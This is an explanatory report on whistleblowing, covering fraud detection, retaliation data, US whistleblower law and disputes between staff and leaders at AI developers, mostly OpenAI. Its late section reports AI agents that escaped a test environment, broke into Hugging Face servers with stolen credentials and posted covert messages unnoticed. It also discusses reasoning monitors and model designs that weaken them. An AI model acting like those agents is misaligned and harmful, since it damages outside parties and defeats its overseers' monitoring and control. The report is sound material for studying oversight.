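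### Tips to fraud examiners

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Tips have been the most common method in every edition since 1996. Employees provided 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds this way.

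That share is higher than the 17 per cent in Dyck and colleagues' study, but the two samples cover very different offences. ACFE studies people who misuse their employer's resources to enrich themselves. Ninety per cent of its cases involved theft or misuse of assets, only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, and the median loss was $104,000. Management usually wants to catch an employee who is stealing from the company. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel such as a hotline most often told their direct supervisor, who received 32 per cent of these reports.

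Organisations with formal reporting channels had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without. This too is only an association, since an organisation that sets up a hotline probably has other controls. ACFE's members also chose which cases to submit, and the sample leaves out frauds that nobody suspected, because no one would have hired an examiner to investigate them.

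### Private companies and powerful leaders

Dyck and colleagues' samples contain only listed companies and do not separate out those controlled by founders, so the results apply more directly to Enron than to Theranos or FTX. Short sellers and stock analysts exposed 43 of the 152 frauds in the first study, but they have little involvement with companies whose shares do not trade. A private company also has no daily share price whose fall could alert lawyers, and it publishes much less about its accounts. Employees, regulators and the press would have to expose more of the fraud at such companies, or more of it would stay hidden.

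More fraud may stay hidden at smaller listed companies. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the Andersen comparison for companies with less than $750 million in assets, the ratio for securities class actions fell from 0.47 to 0.29. They thought this was because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. A private company with a very high valuation could still attract lawyers and reporters, as Theranos did, so size and private ownership may have different effects.

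ACFE's sample does include private companies, which account for 44 per cent of its cases. Of these studies, ACFE's also comes closest to comparing leaders with less powerful people. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 14 for managers and 8 for other employees. The median losses were $475,000, $125,000 and $50,000 respectively.

Employees' fear of reporting the boss may partly explain the figures, but executives can also override the checks that catch other employees, and they have more opportunity to falsify financial statements, a type of fraud that takes about two years to detect. The figures do not separate these effects. They also put the owner of a small shop in the same group as the chief executive of a large company.

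None of these studies tests whether fraud takes longer to surface when a chief executive has more power over the board. Dyck and colleagues' finding about tall hierarchies is relevant but indirect, because it compares industries by their typical number of management layers. Even a leader with complete control may be in direct email contact with junior staff, as Holmes was with Shultz.

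## Surveys, complaint records and experiments on retaliation and protection

About half of employees who see misconduct do not report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025). The ethics consultancy collected more than 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies in 58 countries. Companies that agree to such a survey probably care more about ethics than most, so employees elsewhere may be less likely to report misconduct.

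American surveys have found higher rates of reporting. In 2011, 65 per cent of US workers who had seen wrongdoing said they reported it, and 22 per cent of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Of the workers who kept quiet, 46 per cent said they feared retaliation. By 2018 the share who reported wrongdoing had risen to a record 69 per cent, but the rate of retaliation had doubled in two years, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* (2018).

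The 2018 figures come from the Global Business Ethics Survey, run by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit. Jaeger reports that the 2023 edition covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries. Of those who had reported misconduct, 46 per cent said they had suffered retaliation, according to BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* (2026).

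### Why self-reports can mislead

Reported retaliation can rise or fall because of changes in a survey's wording or sample, or because respondents must decide for themselves whether a manager's coldness counts as retaliation. American employers probably did not become twice as vindictive in two years. Comparisons between countries are just as hard to interpret. In 2018 India had both the highest rate of reporting, 82 per cent, and the highest rate of retaliation, 74 per cent, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey*. China had the lowest rate of retaliation, 29 per cent. Employers in India may punish more of the people who report, but respondents in some countries may also be less willing to criticise an employer to a stranger.

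Individual answers can be wrong in either direction. An employee who misses a promotion after making a report may wrongly blame the report, while another may never learn that a former manager gave a bad reference. Surveys of people in work also leave out anyone who lost a job for reporting and has not found another. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a study of staff at a large American military base, found that women were more likely than men to perceive retaliation. Managers may have treated women worse, or women may have been more likely to recognise retaliation.

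Asking people what they would do is even less reliable. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. People's characteristics, their circumstances and the type of wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. Circumstances also seemed to best predict who suffered retaliation.

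In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos checked whistleblowers' accounts against other records. They studied up to 1,168 people who had filed *qui tam* suits, which accuse a company of defrauding the government. In more than a third of cases, the whistleblower said the company had fired them, and in only 21 per cent did the whistleblower say it had not retaliated at all. But people whose employers respond well rarely sue, and those who do sue have a reason to describe the employer harshly.

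The researchers therefore compared the whistleblowers with colleagues who held similar jobs at the same companies. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500. This loss is much smaller than the lawsuits suggest, but the measure is crude because it uses the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

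Eighty-nine of the whistleblowers had usable profiles on a professional networking site. They took about a year on average to find new work, and 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as their old one. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the financial cost, while middle and senior managers lost little. This fits Near and Miceli's prediction that organisations more readily punish people they can do without.

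### What Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protect

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. The law covers reports to a supervisor, someone at the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

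Watkins's meeting with Lay would have qualified for protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if the act had existed at the time. The act does not cover talking to a reporter, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors whom the company had fired for speaking to the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. The act would not have protected Theranos's laboratory staff either, because the company never listed its shares.

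The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for whistleblowers. If an insider's information leads the SEC to impose penalties of more than $1 million, the agency pays the insider 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. An SEC rule adopted under the act forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible violations.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
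| Companies covered | Listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors | Any company that may have broken securities law, including private ones |
| Who must receive the report | A manager or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | The SEC |
| Where to complain of retaliation | The Labor Department | Federal court |
| Usual deadline | 180 days | Six years |
| Compensation for lost pay | The amount lost | Twice the amount lost |
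| Reward | None | 10 to 30 per cent |

The requirement to tell the SEC comes from the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had reported suspected violations to senior management, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. He sued under Dodd-Frank, but the Court ruled unanimously that he could not, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

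The ruling puts employees at a disadvantage if they report only to managers, as most companies ask. They have six months to complain and can recover their lost pay, whereas someone who also writes to the SEC before the company retaliates has years to sue and can recover double that amount. A well-advised employee therefore has good reason to go to the SEC at the outset, even if an internal report might have solved the problem.

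### How claims fare

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The burden of proof, which Congress took from the aviation law, favours employees as written.

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined every whistleblower decision from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13 (3.6 per cent). Judges decided 93 and found for the employee in six (6.5 per cent).

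Most employees who lost did so before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. Two-thirds of the claims that OSHA rejected, and 95 per cent of those that judges rejected, failed because the employee had missed a deadline or because the company, the report or the punishment fell outside the act. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the deadline, which was then only 90 days. Dodd-Frank later extended it to 180 days, as Moberly had recommended. Judges also rejected claims from employees who had reported fraud in general rather than securities fraud in particular, a distinction few employees would think to make when writing to a manager.

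When OSHA did consider whether a report had led to the punishment, employees won 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before judges. Moberly concluded that OSHA was demanding more proof than the law required. The judges' figure is based on only nine cases, five of which employees won, and employees with weak cases may have given up before a hearing. But there is other evidence that OSHA's investigations were poor. A 2010 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80 per cent of whistleblower investigations lacked at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

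By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, the Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported. Employers' lawyers attributed this to weak complaints. They could be partly right, since anyone can file without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. Moberly acknowledged that the figures cannot show how many of the claims had merit.

OSHA has published outcomes for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023. The table adds up the six years and compares them with Moberly's.

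| Outcome of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints at OSHA | 2002–05 | 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 13 (2.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 57 (11.6%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 348 (70.9%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Employee withdrew or went to court | 72 (14.7%) | 172 (21.4%) |
| Sent to arbitration | 1 (0.2%) | Not listed |
| Total | 491 | 803 |

OSHA now finds for employees even less often, but settlements have become more common. Companies may settle the strongest claims before OSHA can rule on them, or they may pay small sums to get rid of weak ones. The settlement amounts would help to show which explanation is right, but OSHA and the judges' office refused to give them to Moberly. If every settlement counts as a success, about one complaint in five succeeded in the later period.

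Few people use the law. OSHA opened 106 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in 2023, a small number for a country with thousands of listed companies if anywhere near 46 per cent of people who report misconduct suffer retaliation. Part of the gap arises because most workplace reports concern matters other than fraud. Some employees probably do not know about the filing deadline, and others may have decided that a claim was not worth the trouble.

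The Supreme Court made these claims somewhat easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, who analysed mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research, and UBS later fired him. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt hostility about it.

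This matters because a manager can sincerely believe that someone who keeps raising problems does not fit in, and fire them for it without wanting revenge. It is also very hard to prove what a manager privately intended. Even so, Murray did not get his money. In February 2025, 13 years after he lost his job, the appeals court threw out the verdict again because of another phrase in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial.

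OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases under all the laws it enforces rose to 3,352, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. That is about 29 new cases per employee, up from 22 in 2023. In its 2027 budget, the White House proposed moving most of OSHA's whistleblower work, including Sarbanes-Oxley cases, to an Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 OSHA staff. OSHA would keep only workplace-safety cases.

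### Testing company hotlines

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested whether companies' hotlines work. He randomly sampled 250 of 685 large and medium-sized American companies and sent almost all of the 250 four messages, one each about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each message described something that might be about to happen and asked what to do. He sent the messages online or by email, in random order over two months, and gave each company two weeks to reply.

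A fifth of the companies' hotlines had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a web link to the wrong page or an email address that rejected messages. When a message got through, about 90 per cent of companies replied in time.

An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), adds that 13 per cent of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. Those companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations or signs of weak internal controls. They may want to keep problems quiet, or they may have learned that anonymous tips are hard to investigate. In the bribery case, companies with signs of weak controls also tended to tell the sender to go ahead without asking for details.

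The test probably makes hotlines look better than they are, because large companies are more likely to have staff dedicated to the work. It also ended with the company's reply, and a company can reply politely and then do nothing. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security company, who found more than seven hotline calls dating back two years that could have exposed a theft much earlier. ADT lost more than $100,000 but might have lost only $7,000 if somebody had investigated the first call.

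None of the four messages accused a chief executive. In a separate experiment, described in the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), researchers gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation that executives had committed financial misconduct. The members judged how credible it was and decided how much to spend investigating it. They could fail to investigate adequately when the allegation came through an anonymous channel. Anonymity protects the person reporting, but it also prevents directors from asking follow-up questions or judging how much that person could have known.

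Hotline tips sometimes force out senior executives. A tip at Chemours, an American chemicals company, led to the departure of its chief executive and finance chief, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). The executives had shifted the timing of payments to meet cash targets that helped determine their bonuses. The audit committee ran the inquiry, so the accused executives did not control it. As at WorldCom, they did not control the board either.

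### Job security and rewards

Higher unemployment benefits make losing a job less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in these benefits to test whether employees report more when retaliation would cost them less. After an increase, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit.

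The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than the possibility that states raised benefits when workplaces were becoming more dangerous for other reasons. The result suggests that some employees already knew about violations but kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

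American employers can normally dismiss people without giving a reason, but over time many states adopted an exception that forbids firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) finds that injuries fell substantially where states adopted the exception, and attributes to it 14 per cent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. This effect cannot all be credited to whistleblowing, because the exception also protected compensation claims. Such a law may do some good even if few employees ever invoke it successfully, because employers may change their behaviour to avoid lawsuits.

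Rewards, by contrast, give people a reason to report even if they still expect to suffer for it. The health-care frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied suggest that money helps, but health care differs from other industries in many ways. A laboratory experiment can change only the reward.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment for *Motivating Whistleblowers* in which some participants played managers, who could break a rule to make money for their firm at the expense of other participants playing the public. Others played employees, who saw what the manager had done and could report it. The researchers varied whether employees earned a reward for reporting and whether members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the employees.

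Rewards made employees considerably more likely to report. Some psychologists had feared that payment would weaken moral motives by making whistleblowers look greedy, but the researchers found little sign of this. When the public judged them, people reported more if the public could see the harm that the fraud caused, and less if it could not. In 2019 Gill faced a public that could not see the harm. Wirecard's shareholders had no way to see that the customers were fictitious, and many resented his attacks on the company.

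The participants risked only small sums and would never need a reference from the manager they reported. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards and moral motives can coexist than of how large a reward would persuade someone to risk a career. Dey and colleagues estimate that a *qui tam* whistleblower can expect about $140,000 on average. That would cover a loss of $6,000 a year for about 23 years, but many people who file receive nothing.

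### Hiding a tip among other inspections

A whistleblower who stays anonymous may still be exposed by the regulator's response. If inspectors come only when somebody has complained, their arrival tells the boss that there was a complaint. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, built a formal model of this problem, which in simplified form runs as follows:

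1. The regulator decides how often to inspect after a tip and how often to inspect without one.
2. The boss decides whether to break the rules, and threatens to punish the employee if inspectors come.
3. The employee decides whether to send a tip, which the boss cannot see.
4. Inspectors come or stay away. If they come, the boss carries out the threat.

Suppose the chance of a tip is $p$, and the regulator inspects with probability $h$ after a tip and $l$ without one. When inspectors arrive, the probability that somebody tipped them off is

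$$\frac{ph}{ph+(1-p)l}$$

With a 20 per cent chance of a tip, a regulator that follows up every tip and otherwise inspects 2 per cent of the time makes a tip 93 per cent likely once inspectors arrive. If it inspects after 80 per cent of tips and 50 per cent of the time otherwise, the figure falls to 29 per cent. Here is what each policy means for 1,000 workplaces:

| | Inspect after 100% of tips, 2% otherwise | Inspect after 80% of tips, 50% otherwise |
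|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 200 | 200 |
| Tips that lead to an inspection | 200 | 160 |
| Tips missed | 0 | 40 |
| Inspections without a tip | 16 | 400 |
| Total inspections | 216 | 560 |
| Probability of a tip, given an inspection | 93% | 29% |

The extra uncertainty helps mainly by forcing bosses to carry out their threats more often. Under the first policy, bosses who have frightened everyone into silence have to punish people at only 2 per cent of workplaces. Under the second, they have to do so at half of them, although nobody has said anything. Firing or harassing staff also hurts the boss, and staff who expect punishment whatever they do have little reason to keep quiet.

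Under the second policy, a tip also adds less to the employee's risk, raising the chance of an inspection, and so of punishment, by 30 percentage points instead of 98. But the tip is also less useful, because it does less to bring about an inspection. An employee who cares only about getting an inspection may be no more willing to report than before, unless the boss finds the threat too burdensome to maintain.

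To protect whistleblowers in this example, the regulator ignores a fifth of the tips and carries out about two and a half times as many inspections. Ignoring a tip about falsified expenses for a few months may do little harm, but ignoring one about a dangerous blood test could injure patients. One compromise that needs fewer inspections is to inspect after 80 per cent of tips and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. This would take 320 inspections, and the chance that any given inspection followed a tip would be 50 per cent.

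The second policy could still uncover more wrongdoing if it leads enough people to come forward. If the share of workplaces with a tip rose from 20 per cent to more than 25, the regulator would follow up more tips than under the first policy, even while ignoring one in five. Nobody has shown that employees would respond this strongly, but Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found an increase in complaints, which suggests that some do respond when retaliation becomes less of a threat.

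A regulator also cannot assume that a workplace with no tips is safe, since the boss may have intimidated everyone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest changing the inspection policy and watching how the number of tips changes. If tips increase when retaliation becomes harder, fear was probably keeping some people from reporting.

Actual inspections often reveal more than those in the model. Employees' complaints trigger more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025), so an inspected employer can reasonably suspect a complaint. At Theranos, CMS mentioned a complaint in the name of its survey. Random inspections also do little to protect a whistleblower whose tip contains details that only two or three people knew, because the inspectors' first questions may identify the source.

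## What happened when AI company staff challenged their leaders

Staff at AI developers have challenged their leaders over honesty, safety testing and contact with outsiders. None of these disputes involves an established fraud. Most resemble the argument over gaps in Boeing's 787, in which insiders and managers disagreed about how dangerous the gaps were. In several of the AI disputes, the two sides still disagree about basic facts. Nearly all the well-known cases come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI may have treated critics worse than other developers did, but it also gets more press attention, so more of its disputes probably become public.

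| Dispute | First channel | Leaders' response | Alleged retaliation | Decisive actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's honesty, 2023 | Independent directors | Altman returned after five days | None by the time he returned | Staff who threatened to leave |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | The press | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Threat to cancel equity | The press |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo, 2023–24 | Colleagues, then directors | A warning, later dismissal | Dismissal | None |
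| Monitoring of new models, 2026 | Executives | Testing carried on | None reported | No person; a security breach forced changes |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Managers, directors and outside evaluators | Dismissal | Dismissal | None so far |

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in November 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, held one of the board's six seats and had no direct stake in the business, so he was formally easier to remove than Holmes or Braun. On 17 November four directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

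One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. He testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear.

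Sutskever's memo went to directors who could dismiss Altman and whom he did not control. Few of the earlier whistleblowers reached people in that position. But the directors did little to check the memo. Sutskever testified that most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they were about. He said he had learned from the episode how important first-hand knowledge is.

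The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. Two of the new directors oversaw the review. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

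The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with a November 2023 Reuters report, which Warren and Trahan cited in a letter to Altman. Reuters' unnamed sources said that researchers had warned the board about an AI breakthrough shortly before the dismissal. Both accounts could be right if the directors received such a warning but did not base their decision on it.

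Employees had more power over the outcome than the directors did. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them, so the threat was credible. Sutskever signed the letter too. He testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had told them very little about its reasons. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If Altman returned, the sale could go ahead. If most employees left for Microsoft, the shares of anyone who stayed might be worth almost nothing. Once most people had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, even an employee who suspected that the board was right had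 good reason to sign.

Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the new board stood by him in the following months. Holmes kept her post because she could outvote everyone else. Altman didn't have voting control, but the directors couldn't run an AI company without its researchers.

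### Exit agreements that tied equity to silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and broke it, they could lose equity they had already earned over several years as part of their pay.

Owning shares in a start-up already discourages employees from harming it, as it did at WeWork, but employees there stood to lose their shares' value only if the company collapsed. Under OpenAI's terms, an employee could lose all their equity for one critical remark, even while the company thrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign the terms and, according to the *New York Times*, was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth.

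Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. The threat could still deter employees from speaking, because they could not know that OpenAI would not carry it out.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that Altman had to backtrack. Within about a week of Vox's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Press coverage was decisive, and it got results far faster than at Wirecard. The documents were hard to dispute, and OpenAI lost little by withdrawing the terms. The terms had also angered current employees, whom the company had good reason to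 keep.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chairman of the SEC that they had filed a complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), they alleged that the company had illegally issued restrictive severance and non-disclosure terms. They said the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower reward. Senator Chuck Grassley got a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling "protected disclosures to government regulators" (Grassley, 2024).

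Schatz (2024) and four other senators had also written to Altman that July, asking whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. They also asked about agreements that might have kept employees from warning regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. OpenAI had already given up the equity threat, so neither the SEC nor the senators brought that about. The complaint was about whether an employee could go to a regulator at all, an issue the press had largely missed.

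### The Right to Warn letter and the departures of 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and about half signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to accept anonymous reports, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

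The letter asked for better channels for raising concerns but did not describe a specific incident. This meant no one could accuse the signers of leaking, but it also left regulators with nothing to verify. Most OpenAI employees seemed content under the new board, according to Platformer.

A more specific complaint concerned OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni model, released in May 2024. The *Washington Post* reported that the company had rushed its safety tests to meet the launch date, despite employees' concerns. According to Press Herald, a spokeswoman said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

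Many critics left. Jan Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever on controlling future AI systems, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Fortune, 2024). Some may have gone for better offers, but their departures still meant that fewer people inside were likely to notice a problem and object to it.

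Former employees can still provide evidence. In April 2025 a group of them asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from moving control away from its non-profit, calling the plan a "palpable threat" to OpenAI's mission (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Within two weeks, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. Both attorneys general were already examining the plan, so the letter probably added to existing pressure. But unlike the recipients of the Right to Warn letter, they had legal power over the decision.

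### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike and Sutskever's team, was one of the few employees who did not sign the 2023 letter supporting Altman. He wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and, after a serious security incident, shared it with board members. By his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, later searched for a reason to dismiss him, and told him it would not have fired him without the memo. The blogger Zvi describes these events in *OpenAI #8*.

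OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information first reported this in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

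Both explanations could be partly true. A company may have a rule against sharing documents and still enforce it more strictly against someone who has annoyed its leaders. It would help to know whether other employees shared similar documents and kept their jobs. Aschenbrenner says such sharing was normal, but nobody independent of both sides has publicly compared his case with others.

A similar dispute became public in February 2026, after OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. She had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report by the campaign group Demand Progress. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees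 this week* reported that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false". The fact that she was dismissed after she raised objections is not enough to establish which account is correct.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The *New York Times* reported this account, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that repeats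 it.

The exchange is much like the one between Ed Pierson and the head of Boeing's 737 programme, where a manager also defended a schedule. In this case, there is more evidence that the warning concerned the actual cause of the trouble. In October OpenAI reran the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. Engineers built the software with the benefit of hindsight, so it might not have done as well in July. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring could have given staff time to intervene.

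After the breach, OpenAI let two outside organisations investigate for six days. These were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. Critics thought the time and access were too limited. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information the two groups could see (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked how the company had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks.

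### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can read that text for signs of trouble. This stops working if a new design lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to weaken this monitoring, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI.

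OpenAI reportedly began investigating a suspected leak after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design improved performance but made its reasoning harder to see. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

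OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking to the press and said they did not know who had. They argued that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

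Each of the three had a different explanation for what OpenAI held against them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. This appears in Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers. The letter adds that he had kept his managers informed, had discussed the work with directors and top executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
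- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026). It did not say what else it had found.

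The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies during an unprecedented investigation, and that they followed the working norms of the time. Dated copies of the policies would help to settle this. The Signal messages would help too, but some may no longer exist. People who care about security often use disappearing messages, so using them is weak evidence of guilt, but the researchers may now be unable to prove what they wrote.

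OpenAI has good reason to keep its model designs from competitors. It also had good reason to let Korbak talk freely to METR, because outside investigators can learn little if their contact is afraid to answer questions. The trouble is that OpenAI both wrote the rules for these conversations and judged whether he had broken them. No independent body is known to have examined the evidence.

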